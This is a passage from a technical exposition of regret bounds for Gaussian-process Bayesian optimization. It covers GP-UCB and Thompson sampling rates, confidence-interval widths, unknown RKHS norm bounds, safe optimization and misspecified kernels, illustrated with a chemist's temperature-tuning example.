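Their proof hides a needle in a haystack. The objective is nearly flat except for one bump of height 2ε, whose location is unknown. Narrow bumps have large norms: under a Matérn kernel, a bump of height ε and width w has a norm of about ε/w^ν. The limit B therefore allows widths down to about (ε/B)^(1/ν). A unit cube with d sides has room for about (1/w)^d = (B/ε)^(d/ν) separate bumps, and any given point is within ε of the best for at most one of them. To get within ε of the maximum, the algorithm has to find out which bump is the real one. Noise makes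 each location expensive to check, at about λ/ε² queries. The total is of order

(λ/ε²)·(B/ε)^(d/ν).

With B = 1, λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and ν = 5/2, there are about six places where the bump could be in two dimensions. Each takes about 100 queries to check, for a total of about 630. In ten dimensions, there are 10,000 places and the total is a million queries. Setting the total equal to T, solving for ε and multiplying by T gives a lower bound on cumulative regret of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)).

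Substituting the newer bound on γ_T into √(γ_T·T) gives the same exponent. Vakili and colleagues point out that SupKernelUCB, which works with independent batches of observations, attains this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the lower bound for Matérn kernels is tight up to those factors. Takeno and Iwazaki note that algorithms with near-optimal guarantees are often impractical or computationally complex.

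The frequentist proof for GP-UCB gives a weaker rate because its width √β_T grows like √γ_T. The regret bound is of order γ_T·√T, so the exponent of T is (2ν+3d)/(4ν+2d). *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu, 2023) lowered this exponent to (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d). For ν = 5/2, the three exponents of T are as follows.

| Number of settings d | Older GP-UCB bound, γ_T·√T | Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu | Lower bound for any algorithm |
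|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.167 | 0.900 | 0.833 |

The older exponent reaches 1 when d = 2ν, which is five settings here. From there on the bound is useless, because f stays between −B and B, so the regret over T rounds cannot exceed 2BT however the chemist picks her settings. The exponent in the bound of Whitehouse and colleagues stays below 1 for every d, but it approaches 1 as d grows, as does the exponent in the lower bound.

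A small difference in the exponent can greatly change the number of queries needed. If R_T = T^a, with no constant in front, the average regret falls to 0.1 when T = 10^(1/(1−a)). For ten settings, that takes 10¹⁰ queries at an exponent of 0.9 and 10⁶ at the lower bound's exponent of 5/6. To halve the average regret again, the chemist would need 1,024 times as many queries in the first case and 64 times as many in the second. The gap between the exponents may come from a loose proof or from GP-UCB itself, because a lower bound for all algorithms does not show that GP-UCB can reach it.

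For the squared exponential kernel, the lower bound is of order √(T·ln^(d/2) T), while √(γ_T·T) gives √(T·ln^(d+1) T). With ten settings (d = 10) and 1,000 queries (T = 1,000), the two expressions differ by a factor of about 330. Vakili and colleagues correctly describe the gap as logarithmic, but they quote the lower bound with ln^d T in place of ln^(d/2) T, an error that Scarlett and colleagues have since corrected.

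Searching many dimensions remains hard even without noise. Takeno and Iwazaki list a bound for GP-UCB with exact observations, also in the frequentist setting. If d < ν, the total regret stays below a constant however long the search runs. If d > ν, it grows like T^((d−ν)/d), up to logarithmic factors. With ν = 5/2 and ten dimensions, the exponent is 0.75, so an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10,000 queries, enough to check each of the 10,000 places where the bump could be once. The other factor of 100 in the lower bound comes from noise.

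### Faster rates for a typical draw

In the Bayesian setting, β_T grows only logarithmically, so the standard regret bound for GP-UCB is √(γ_T·T) up to logarithmic factors. Iwazaki improves this to √T, also up to logarithmic factors, for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. For the squared exponential kernel, Iwazaki improves the bound from √(T·ln^(d+2) T) to √(T·ln² T).

The improvement comes from GP-UCB concentrating its queries near the maximum. With high probability, a function f drawn from the GP has a single highest point x\*, every other local peak is lower by some fixed gap, and near x\* f falls by at least c·‖x − x\*‖² for some positive c. For small η, a query with regret at most η must therefore lie within √(η/c) of x\*. The standard bound already implies that most queries have little regret, so most of them fall in a small ball around x\*. The values of f inside that ball are strongly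 correlated, which keeps the information gain small.

Iwazaki ran GP-UCB for 200 queries in a one-dimensional test with a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2, noise variance 3). The queries gathered around the maximum, and from about the thirtieth query the information gain grew much like ½ ln(1 + t/λ), which is how it would grow if every query fell on the same point.

For a Matérn kernel, the shrinking ball completely cancels the growth of γ_T if 2ν + d ≤ ν². At ν = 5/2, the condition becomes 5 + d ≤ 6.25, which holds only for d = 1. For d = 2, ν must be at least 2.73, and for d = 10, at least 4.32. If the condition fails, the method still lowers the exponent, but not to ½.

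Takeno and Iwazaki need only ν > 2 for their √T bound on Thompson sampling, whatever the number of settings, because they apply the shrinking argument repeatedly. Each pass limits how many queries can have regret above some threshold, places the remaining queries in a smaller ball, and uses that ball to justify a lower threshold. With ν = 5/2 and ten settings, the thresholds are T^(−0.1), T^(−0.2), T^(−0.3) and T^(−0.4), leaving out logarithms. The last one is T^(−1/ν), where the information available inside the ball no longer grows as a power of T. With two settings, the second pass is enough to reach this point. If ν is 2 or less, the thresholds never become low enough. The same argument relaxes the condition for GP-UCB.

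A rate of √T with ten settings is compatible with the lower bound of T^0.833 because the hard functions in the lower bound change with T. Their bumps are about T^(−ν/(2ν+d)) high, which for ten settings is 0.1 at a million queries and 0.01 at 10¹², so no single gap or curvature describes all of them. But a draw from the GP is fixed before the search starts, and its gap and curvature stay the same as T grows. Iwazaki therefore expects his method not to improve the worst-case frequentist rate.

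The drawback is that the constants depend on the draw's gap, its curvature at the peak and its largest absolute value. A draw with two almost equal peaks has a tiny gap, so its bound can be enormous. Nobody has worked out how these quantities vary with the failure probability, so the theorem gives no bound on the regret averaged over draws. Iwazaki also warns that the dependence on d has moved into the constants, and that the bound can grow faster than T if d increases even as slowly as ln T. His proof for the squared exponential kernel contains a factor of 4^d, which is about a million when d = 10, and a separate term of order ln^(2d+4) T. For fixed d that term eventually becomes negligible, but when d = 10 it exceeds √T·ln T, ignoring constants, until T passes 10¹¹⁰.

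In one dimension, the power of T probably cannot be improved. Iwazaki cites a 2018 result by Scarlett that the expected regret in this case is at least of order √T. Scarlett's algorithm reaches √(T·ln T), but it requires the gap and curvature constants in advance, whereas GP-UCB does not. Takeno and Iwazaki list a rigorous proof of optimality for high-probability bounds as an open problem.

### Domains too large to explore

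All of these rates describe searches long enough to find the maximum. A chemist with ten settings and a thousand runs may never get near it, and she might reasonably ask how good a result she can expect anyway. Wüthrich, Schölkopf and Krause (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains*, answer a version of this question for N options and T noise-free queries, where T is much smaller than N. They assume a known Gaussian prior with mean zero and measure the result as a fraction of the expected global maximum. For large T, their algorithms find a value of at least about

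√(ln T / ln N)

of that maximum, for any covariance among the options.

The formula comes from the fact that the largest of n independent standard normal values is about √(2 ln n). Sampling T of N independent options therefore finds a value about √(ln T / ln N) times the overall maximum. No algorithm can do better when the options are independent, because a result at one gives no information about the others. The theorem shows that correlations between options never make the guarantee worse.

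With N = 10²⁰ options, for instance ten settings with 100 values each, a million queries cover one option in 10¹⁴. The exact form of the bound, which holds from T = 500, then guarantees about 40% of the expected maximum. By the approximate formula, the number of queries needed rises steeply with the target, from N^0.25 (100,000) for half of the maximum to N^0.81 (more than 10¹⁶) for 90%. For a fixed target, the number of queries is a power of N, and N grows exponentially with the number of settings. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that this is the worst case over all covariances, and that particular kernels may do much better.

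Random search does not achieve the same guarantee, even though the bound is the same for every prior. For example, the prior could fix the value of all but one of N = 10²⁰ options at exactly zero. An algorithm that uses the prior queries the uncertain option first, whereas random search finds it with probability T/N, which is one in 10¹⁴ for a million queries.

The theorem covers slightly modified versions of GP-UCB and expected improvement. They search for the minimum as well as the maximum, and in each round they query the point they estimate would extend the observed range the most. The proof relies on this symmetry, and it is an open question whether the standard one-sided rules have the same guarantee. The bound applies only to simple regret.

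## How wide the confidence intervals must be

GP-UCB's regret bound is proportional to √β_T, the number of standard deviations its confidence intervals extend on each side of μ. If the chemist doubles this width, her bound doubles, and she may run each poor temperature four times as often before its score falls below the best yield. If the width is too small, the bound no longer applies. For much the same search, the widths in published theorems range from under 4 to nearly 1,000, and some popular software uses 2.

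### Widths for a draw from the prior

In the Bayesian setting with N points to choose from, Srinivas and colleagues use

β_t = 2 ln(N t² π² / (6δ)).

This value of β_t comes from a union bound. Each interval fails with probability at most e^(−β_t/2) = 6δ/(π² N t²), and since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these bounds add up to δ over all points and rounds. With 1,000 points, t = 100 and δ = 0.1, β_t is 37.8 and √β_t is 6.15. With the same t and δ, √β_t rises to 7.2 for a million points and to only 48 for 10⁵⁰⁰ points, roughly the number of possible hundred-word texts.

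For a continuous domain with d settings, each with a range of length r, the grid argument leads to

β_t = 2 ln(2π² t² / (3δ)) + 2d ln(t² d b r √(ln(4da/δ))).

The constants a and b describe how rare steep slopes are under the prior. The slope along any given setting exceeds L somewhere with probability at most a·e^(−L²/b²). With a = 1, br = 10 and the same t and δ, √β_t is 7.15 for one setting and 17.9 for ten.

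These widths grow with t because the failure probabilities of all rounds have to add up to δ. Randomizing the width avoids this growth. *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that Takeno and colleagues published in 2023, in which GP-UCB draws a new β_t each round from a two-parameter exponential distribution. Each draw is a constant plus an exponentially distributed amount. For a finite set of N points, a slightly sharper union bound shows that β = 2 ln(N/(2u)) keeps f_max below the highest score with probability at least 1 − u in the current round. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, β becomes 2 ln(N/2) plus an exponential variable with mean 2, and the highest score is on average at least as large as f_max. For 1,000 points, the average β is 14.4 in every round.

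This is enough to bound the regret averaged over draws of f, but not the regret of an unlucky run. The 2025 paper also warns that the result depends strongly on the problem, the definition of regret and the distribution of β_t, so other methods cannot simply use the randomized width.

### Widths for a fixed function

In the frequentist setting, the width has to cover every function with norm at most B. Srinivas and colleagues proved that this one is enough:

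β_t = 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ).

With B = 1, γ_t = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.1, √β_t is 994. A function of norm 1 is already known to lie between −1 and 1, so the chemist learns nothing new from the interval until σ falls to about 0.001.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a far smaller width:

√β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. Any mean-zero noise that stays between −R and R qualifies. With R = 0.5 and the other values as before, the width is 3.6. The surrogate here has λ just above 1 instead of equal to the noise variance, which makes σ larger, so the two widths are not directly comparable.

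B and R account for two separate sources of error in μ. The posterior formula pulls estimates towards zero, so μ would be off even if the results had no noise. For example, if the true yield at 60 °C is 1 and λ = 1, one exact observation there gives μ = 0.5. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that this bias is at most B·σ(x). The rest of the error comes from noise in the measured yields, which the formula weights and sums along with the true yields.

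If the chemist had fixed all her temperatures in advance, a width of B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)) would be enough at any one temperature, because the squared weights in the sum add up to at most σ²/λ. With λ = 1, that width is 2.2. But she chooses each temperature after seeing earlier noisy results, and she needs the intervals to hold at every temperature and in every round.

To cover this case, Chowdhury and Gopalan start from a fixed function g and, taking R = 1, consider the quantity

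exp(Σ g(x_s)·ε_s − ½ Σ g(x_s)²),

where ε_s is the noise in round s. Its expected value is at most 1 in every round, whatever rule picks the x_s. They then average it over functions g drawn from the GP. The average is still at most 1 in expectation, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. It becomes large whenever the noise happens to resemble some smooth function, which is the kind of noise that could mislead the surrogate. Solving for the noise gives a limit that contains ½ ln det(I + K), the information gained from the queries, and γ_{t−1} is an upper bound on that.

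The formula includes γ because the algorithm chooses queries in response to noisy results, and this term can widen the intervals a lot. With ten settings and ν = 5/2, γ_T is of order 10,000 after a million queries, ignoring constants. The width is then about 72.

The chemist can save some of this by using the information she has actually gained. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give a width of this kind, to which they add a further term if f lies outside the assumed class. In terms of the information gain I, it is

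√β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(1/δ) + 2 I_{t−1}).

With 20 unrelated temperatures, 1,000 runs, λ = 0.25, R = 0.5, B = 1 and δ = 0.1, using γ = 53.0 gives a width of 11.5. If all the runs were at one temperature, the information gain would be only 4.1 and the width 4.6. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) likewise notes that bounds computed from the observed data are typically less conservative than those based on γ. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) reports that, in numerical experiments, its data-dependent bounds were sharp enough for concrete applications. All of these bounds still need a value for B.

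### Why B cannot be read off the data

A finite set of results can give a lower bound on the norm but never an upper bound. If the chemist measures yields of exactly +1 and −1 at two temperatures with correlation 0.5, she knows B must be at least 2. But a narrow peak between those temperatures could raise the true curve's norm to 20 or 200 without changing either result. The norm of a fitted function is therefore a poor guide to the true norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites earlier work which observed that the fitted norm underestimates the true one.

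Expert knowledge doesn't supply the norm bound B either. A chemist may know that yield changes by at most 0.5 per degree, but that bounds the slope, not the norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that deriving B from reasonable prior knowledge currently appears impossible in practically relevant cases, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge.

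Not knowing the norm bound B is a less serious problem when only regret matters. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the user can guess a value of B and keep doubling it. If the true norm is 20 and the first guess is 1, five doublings are enough, and the earlier rounds add only a finite amount to the regret. But the chemist never learns which guess was the first valid one, so she has to keep widening the intervals.

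Doubling does not help if a single bad query is unacceptable. SafeOpt and related algorithms query a point only if the lower end of its interval is above a safety limit, so their safety depends on B being large enough from the start. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* deliberately uses an invalid norm bound of 2.5 in an experiment with δ = 0.01, and concludes that such bounds easily lead to safety violations.

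A very large B can also stop a safe search from trying anything new. Suppose yields below 0 are unsafe, the chemist has run 60 °C until she knows its yield is 1, and she can set only whole degrees. Under the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 10 °C, the surrogate gives μ = 0.995 and σ = 0.10 at 61 °C. With a width of 3.6, the lower end of the interval is 0.64, so she may try 61 °C. Raising B from 1 to 10 raises the width to 12.6 and lowers the lower end to −0.26. The lower end is no higher at any other untried temperature, so she can never leave 60 °C.

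Some algorithms therefore estimate the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) does this instead of requiring the user to supply B, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting search is safe with high probability. Since observations alone cannot rule out a peak that has not been sampled, I expect any such proof to need a further assumption about which functions are plausible.

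### Widths used in practice

Most users choose a width far below the theoretical ones. Srinivas and colleagues did so in their experiments on functions drawn from a squared exponential GP over 1,000 points. The β_t of their theorem was competitive, but they found by cross-validation that a β_t five times smaller worked better. This narrows the intervals by a factor of √5, or 2.24, so in round 100, √β_t is 2.75 instead of 6.15. The union bound on the chance of a failure in that round is then 1,000 × e^(−3.78) = 22.7, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

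The smaller width can still work because the union bound is loose. It counts the errors at neighbouring points separately, although they are nearly the same. It also ensures that all 1,000 intervals hold, whereas the regret of a round depends on only two of them, at the best point and at the point queried.

Chowdhury and Gopalan tested their width on functions from the RKHS over 30,000 rounds, and the algorithm that used it had the lowest regret of the methods they compared. They calculated B from the test function itself, which a real user cannot do. On sensor data they set γ_t to 1, a value they found by cross-validation. With this setting, the old and new versions of GP-UCB performed the same on the temperature readings, and Thompson sampling beat both. Expected improvement did better than all of these on two standard test functions where no algorithm knew the kernel. Chowdhury and Gopalan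 conjecture that GP-UCB and Thompson sampling are less robust to the choice of kernel than expected improvement is.

Software often keeps the width constant. MATLAB's toolbox uses two standard deviations, and BoTorch, a widely used Python library, lets the user fix β. The table compares the widths for 1,000 points, t = 100, δ = 0.1, B = 1, R = 0.5 and γ = 10. Its third column gives the number of runs needed at one temperature to narrow the interval to 0.5 on each side. These numbers use λ = 1 for Chowdhury and Gopalan and λ = 0.25 for the rest.

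| Width | √β | Runs needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, fixed function | 994 | 989,000 | Regret bound for every f with norm at most B |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 3.6 | 51 | Regret bound for every f with norm at most B |
| Srinivas and colleagues, draw from the prior | 6.15 | 38 | Regret bound with probability 90% |
| Randomized, at its average β | 3.8 | 15 | Bound on average regret |
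| One fifth of the theorem's β | 2.75 | 8 | None |
| Constant | 2 | 4 | None |

If the model is right, an interval of two standard deviations misses the true value 4.6% of the time. With 20 independent temperatures, all the intervals hold at once only 39% of the time. Intervals of this width may be good enough for a month of experiments. In a longer run, the score of the best temperature has a fixed chance of dropping below the yield of the second best and staying there, and the regret then grows in proportion to T.

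### Calibration on average

One way to check a surrogate is to hold back some results and count how many fall inside its 95% intervals. If 95% do, the surrogate is calibrated on average. The confidence event requires more than this, because the search does not pick its points at random.

Suppose 1,000 temperatures all have a true yield of 0, and the chemist has an unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.1. Her 95% intervals extend 0.196 on each side and contain the truth at about 950 temperatures, so checking temperatures at random would reveal nothing wrong. But the search picks the temperature with the highest estimate. That estimate is on average 0.32 too high, and its interval almost never contains 0. A correct prior would prevent this, because the posterior mean pulls extreme estimates toward the prior mean.

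Running the experiment at that temperature corrects such an overestimate. An underestimate is worse, and a check on held-out points can miss it too. A surrogate might be accurate everywhere except in a narrow band around the true peak, where its intervals are too low. If the band covers 5% of the range, the intervals contain the true values at 95% of randomly chosen points, yet the search may never enter the band.

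Recalibration methods adjust the width as results come in. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov proposed this for Bayesian optimization, and online conformal prediction, which sets intervals from past errors, works similarly. In a simple version with a target of 5% misses, the chemist widens her intervals by 0.19 standard deviations after each result that falls outside and narrows them by 0.01 after each one that falls inside. These changes cancel when one result in 20 falls outside. As long as the width stays between 0 and 5 standard deviations, the share of misses over T rounds differs from 5% by at most 25/T, or 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

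This holds for any objective, kernel or noise, but only for the results she observes, averaged over rounds. If she has settled on the second-best temperature, her intervals there can have exactly the right coverage while the interval at the best temperature, which she no longer tries, remains too low. Recalibration may well improve a search in practice, but this kind of coverage cannot replace the confidence event in the regret proof.

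### What wide intervals cost GP-UCB

*Regret Optimality of GP-UCB* (Wang, Zhang and Zou, 2023) addresses the gap between the regret exponents proved for GP-UCB on fixed functions and the lower bound for all algorithms. The original version claimed that GP-UCB attains the optimal rate. The current version replaces this claim with the result that, for Matérn kernels, GP-UCB does not attain the optimal rate when its confidence intervals widen like a power of t.

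The result depends on the product L_t = λ_t·β_t, because a larger λ also keeps σ high. Wang and colleagues show that the expected regret is at least of order

T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) · L_T^(ν/(2ν+d)).

The first factor is the lower bound for any algorithm, and the second is the increase due to wide intervals. If L_T grows like a power of T, so does this increase.

The proof again uses an objective that has a bump of height Δ at one of many possible locations and is zero at the others. After n queries at an empty location, σ² there is roughly λ/n, so the location's score can stay above Δ until GP-UCB has queried it about L_T/Δ² times. Wang and colleagues choose Δ and the number of locations so that querying every empty location that many times takes a constant fraction of the T rounds. If GP-UCB does this, it loses about Δ in each of those rounds. If it does not, some empty location still has a score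 above Δ, and GP-UCB can query the bump only while σ there is also large, which happens in few rounds. Either way, the regret is of order Δ·T.

The theorem requires both β_t and λ_t to grow like powers of t, up to logarithmic factors, where the power may be zero. The probability that the intervals contain f with some room to spare must be at least a fixed constant, and β_t must not grow too fast. For Chowdhury and Gopalan's width, the proof requires ν to be at least about 0.81·d, so at ν = 5/2 there can be at most three settings.

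When d = 1 and ν = 5/2, their β_t grows like T^(1/6), and the regret is at least of order T^0.653, compared with an upper bound of T^0.667 and an optimal rate of T^0.583. Whitehouse and colleagues instead increase λ like T^(d/(2ν+2d)), which keeps the width nearly constant. Substituting this λ into the formula gives a lower bound with the exponent (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d), the same exponent as their upper bound. With this tuning, the gap to the optimal rate comes from GP-UCB, and a better proof could remove only logarithmic factors.

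To reach the optimal rate, L_t would have to grow much more slowly, perhaps only like a power of ln t, or the algorithm would have to change. Widths for functions drawn from a GP grow that slowly, so the result does not conflict with the √T bound Iwazaki proved for smooth draws. For fixed functions, it is hard to prove that such narrow intervals remain valid when each query depends on earlier noise. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) instead changes the algorithm by using data thinning, which splits noisy data into independent parts.

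## When the objective lies outside the assumed function class

The frequentist widths in the previous section are valid only if the objective f belongs to the class the surrogate assumes, which is the set of functions with norm at most B in the kernel's RKHS. A real yield curve may have a kink, or a peak too narrow for any function in that class. Bogunovic and Krause study the case where f is only close to the class. They write f as g + m, where g is the function in the class closest to f and m is the remainder. The misspecification level ε is the largest absolute value of m over all points.

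Even when ε is small, f may have a norm far above B or lie outside the RKHS, because two functions that never differ by more than 0.01 can have very different norms.

### A bias that does not average out

Suppose the kernel treats 60 °C and 61 °C as perfectly correlated, so the surrogate predicts the same yield at both. The true yields are 0.51 and 0.49. The closest function in the class is 0.50 at both, so the approximation error ε is 0.01. If the chemist runs only 61 °C, the noise averages out and the posterior mean μ approaches 0.49 at both temperatures, which is 0.02 too low at 60 °C. The posterior standard deviation σ keeps falling at both. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, 3σ falls below 0.02 after about 5,600 runs. From then on, the interval μ ± 3σ at 60 °C usually misses the true yield, and further runs at 61 °C only narrow it around the wrong value.

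The error in this example is only 2ε, but biases from many measurements can add up. Suppose the surrogate assumes that the effects of 100 additives add, and the chemist measures one unit of each additive alone. If every result is ε = 0.01 above the best additive model, the surrogate's prediction for a mixture with a tenth of a unit of each is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 too high, or ten times ε. In general, d unknown effects can amplify the bias by a factor of √d.

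### Widening the intervals

Bogunovic and Krause limit this amplification for any kernel. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the results, and the squared weights add up to at most σ²/λ. After t queries, the squared biases add up to at most ε²t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the biases therefore shift μ(x) by at most

(ε√t/√λ) · σ(x).

Independent noise partly cancels in such a sum, but a fixed bias can push every term in the same direction, hence the factor √t. Their algorithm, EC-GP-UCB (for enlarged confidence), adds this amount to the usual width and queries the point that maximizes

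μ_{t−1}(x) + (√β_t + ε√t/√λ) · σ_{t−1}(x).

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the extra width is 0.1 standard deviations in round 100, 1 in round 10,000 and 10 in round 1,000,000. The wider intervals contain g, so the rest of the regret proof works for g. The regret measured on f differs from the regret measured on g by at most 2εT.

If the chemist uses ordinary GP-UCB instead, the proof fails at the step that bounds a single round's regret. The interval at the best point x\* needs the enlarged width, but the rule compares scores that use the smaller one. This leaves a term of (ε√t/√λ)·σ(x\*) in the bound. The sum of the variances at the queried points is bounded, but σ(x\*) may stay high if the rule never queries near x\*. At σ(x\*) = 0.5, the leftover term in round 10,000 is 0.5. This gap in the proof does not show that GP-UCB actually incurs that much regret. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks*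 (2025) extends the misspecified analysis to Thompson sampling and bounds its simple regret.

### The penalty and the floor

The regret of EC-GP-UCB is of order

√(β_T·γ_T·T) + εT√γ_T.

For ε = 0.01, T = 10,000 and γ_T = 100, the second term is 0.01 × 10,000 × 10 = 1,000, or 0.1 per round. With the constants from the proof and λ = 1, it is about 3,460. The first term is larger, about γ_T√T = 10,000, because β_T grows like γ_T. If γ_T stayed at 100, the first term per round would fall as T grew while the second stayed constant, and the two would be equal after a million rounds. In practice γ_T grows, and so does the second term's penalty per round, ε√γ_T. For ten settings and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, γ_T is of order 10,000 after a million rounds, so the penalty per round is about 1, as large as the highest yield a function of norm 1 can reach.

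Some of this loss is unavoidable. Bogunovic and Krause consider an objective that is zero everywhere except at one point of a continuous range, where it equals ε. The zero function is in the class and never differs from this objective by more than ε. Every query almost surely returns zero, so no algorithm finds the point, and every algorithm loses ε per round. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 100 on the loss, compared with a penalty of 1,000.

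The remaining factor √γ_T cannot disappear for every kernel, because kernel models include linear models, where γ_T is roughly the number of features d. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) gives the argument. A space with d dimensions has room for a huge number A of unit vectors that are almost at right angles, with inner products of at most √(8 ln A/(d−1)). Let each vector stand for an option, and let one option be worth a and the others nothing. A linear function that points towards the good option predicts a there and almost zero elsewhere. Its largest error is ε if

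a = ε√((d−1)/(8 ln A)).

The learner observes only zeros until it tries the good option, which takes about A/2 attempts. With more options than rounds, its regret is of order √d·εT. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, point out that the features in such examples are uninformative even though they allow an accurate approximation. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that learning can be efficient again if the learner's goal is less demanding.

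The constants in this lower bound matter at realistic sizes. With d = 100 and 20,000 options, a is only 1.12ε, so the argument guarantees a regret of at least about 56 over 10,000 rounds, which is less than the floor of 100. a does not reach 11ε until d = 10,000. The lower bounds therefore do not settle whether the true regret in this section's example is nearer to 100 or to 1,000.

### When ε is unknown

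EC-GP-UCB needs ε as an input, and a chemist who knew how far her model was from the truth would probably have a better model. Bogunovic and Krause therefore propose a second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, which runs in episodes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on queries. In each episode it does the following:

1. Forget the earlier results and start again from the prior, keeping only the list of surviving points.
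2. Query the surviving point with the largest σ, update σ, and repeat until the episode ends.
3. Compute μ from the episode's results and drop every point whose upper end lies below the highest lower end, using the ordinary width with no allowance for ε.

The second step lowers σ at every surviving point, including the best one. GP-UCB cannot guarantee this. After m queries, σ is at most √((1+2λ)γ_m/m) at every surviving point. The bias term contains a factor of √m, which cancels the √m in the denominator of this bound, so the bias in μ at these points is at most ε√((2+1/λ)γ_m). With ε = 0.01, λ = 1 and γ_m = 100, this bound is about 0.17.

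The algorithm may still drop the best point, because its intervals can be wrong. But some point whose value is within twice the bias, here 0.35, of the best point's value always survives the episode. A search of 10,000 queries has only 14 episodes, so these losses add up slowly, and the regret bound has the same order as before, up to logarithmic factors. If ε is zero, the bound reduces to the ordinary one. The drawback is that the chemist has to discard old results and spread her runs over all the surviving temperatures.

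The phased method needs a fixed list of options. When the available options vary at random from round to round, for instance when each batch of raw material allows different settings, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess of ε. Each copy has a regret bound that holds if its guess is large enough. A master algorithm uses the copy with the smallest bound so far, and drops a copy once its results are too poor to fit its bound.

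### Splitting the domain

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the factor √γ_T from the misspecification term for a group of kernels that includes the Matérn family. The resulting regret bound is of order √(γ_T·T) + εT, up to logarithmic factors. Its first term is also smaller than in earlier bounds and has the best possible exponent of T for Matérn kernels.

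In the example with 100 additives, the error became large because one prediction combined 100 biased measurements. Maran and Szepesvári avoid this by fitting a separate surrogate in each region of the domain, using only the queries inside it. The algorithm starts with one region. When the number of queries in a region of side ρ reaches ρ^(−2ν), it halves the region along every setting and fits a new surrogate to each part. In each round it chooses the highest score over all regions, where each score includes an extra width of ε√(N/λ) and N counts only the queries in that region.

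If the chemist's range of 100 °C is scaled to length 1 and ν = 5/2, a region of 50 °C splits after 32 runs, one of 25 °C after 1,024 and one of 12.5 °C after 32,768. More runs in a region give more information about f there, but there is less to learn in a smaller region, because a smooth function varies little over a short distance. The splitting rule balances these two effects, so the information gain in each region grows only like a power of ln T. A local surrogate therefore has few unknowns through which a bias can be amplified, and errors elsewhere in the domain cannot affect it.

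The theorem assumes that when the domain shrinks to a cube of side ρ, the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like a power of ρ and the basis functions stay bounded. The algorithm takes B as an input, as the phased method does, but it also requires ε.

Ignoring logarithms, the new penalty in the example is 100 instead of 1,000. However, the proof multiplies εT by (ln T)^(3/2), which is 28 at T = 10,000 and so exceeds the factor of 10 that it replaces. Other constants aside, the new penalty is smaller only when γ_T exceeds ln³ T. For ν = 5/2, this takes around 40,000 queries with ten settings and about 10³⁴ with one. The first term also contains a factor of 3^d, which is about 59,000 for ten settings. The improvement is mainly in the rates, and it matters most for rough functions of many variables, where γ_T grows almost as fast as T.

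Maran and Szepesvári also study data from points drawn at random in advance. In that setting, ε is amplified by the Lebesgue constant, up to a small additive term. This constant is the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can magnify a bounded error. It grows only logarithmically for one-dimensional periodic kernels whose eigenvalues decrease with frequency. For products of d such kernels, the logarithm is raised to the power 2d − 1, which is 19 for ten settings. Ordinary Matérn and squared exponential kernels on an interval do not automatically meet the conditions, though periodic versions of them do. These results do not carry over directly to a search that picks its own points, so the online algorithm splits the domain instead.

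### An error limit that must hold everywhere

All these penalties depend on the largest error over the domain. Maran and Szepesvári contrast this with supervised learning, where a small average error is often enough. Finding the maximum requires accuracy at particular points, which are not known in advance.

As with calibration, a check at randomly chosen temperatures can miss a narrow band around the peak. If the best function in the class is off by 0.5 in that band and by at most 0.01 elsewhere, ε is 0.5, and over 10,000 rounds with γ_T = 100 the penalty is 50,000. If yields lie between −1 and 1, the chemist's regret cannot exceed 20,000 whatever temperatures she chooses, so the theorem guarantees nothing. She cannot exclude the band from the calculation, because it contains the peak she is looking for.

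The phased algorithm runs without ε, but its regret bound still contains ε, so the chemist cannot compute the bound from her data. Both papers also assume that she knows the kernel and B, and that each result is the true yield plus zero-mean noise.

### Intervals that stay valid under a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, keep the GP as a working model but build confidence intervals that do not rely on the prior being right. For each candidate function, they compute the average likelihood of the results under functions drawn from the prior, then divide it by the likelihood of the results under the candidate. For the true function, this ratio has an expected value of 1 in every round, whatever rule picks the queries. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. The confidence set consists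 of all candidates whose ratio is below 20, so with probability at least 95% it contains the true function in every round. The width of Chowdhury and Gopalan's confidence intervals comes from a similar averaging argument.

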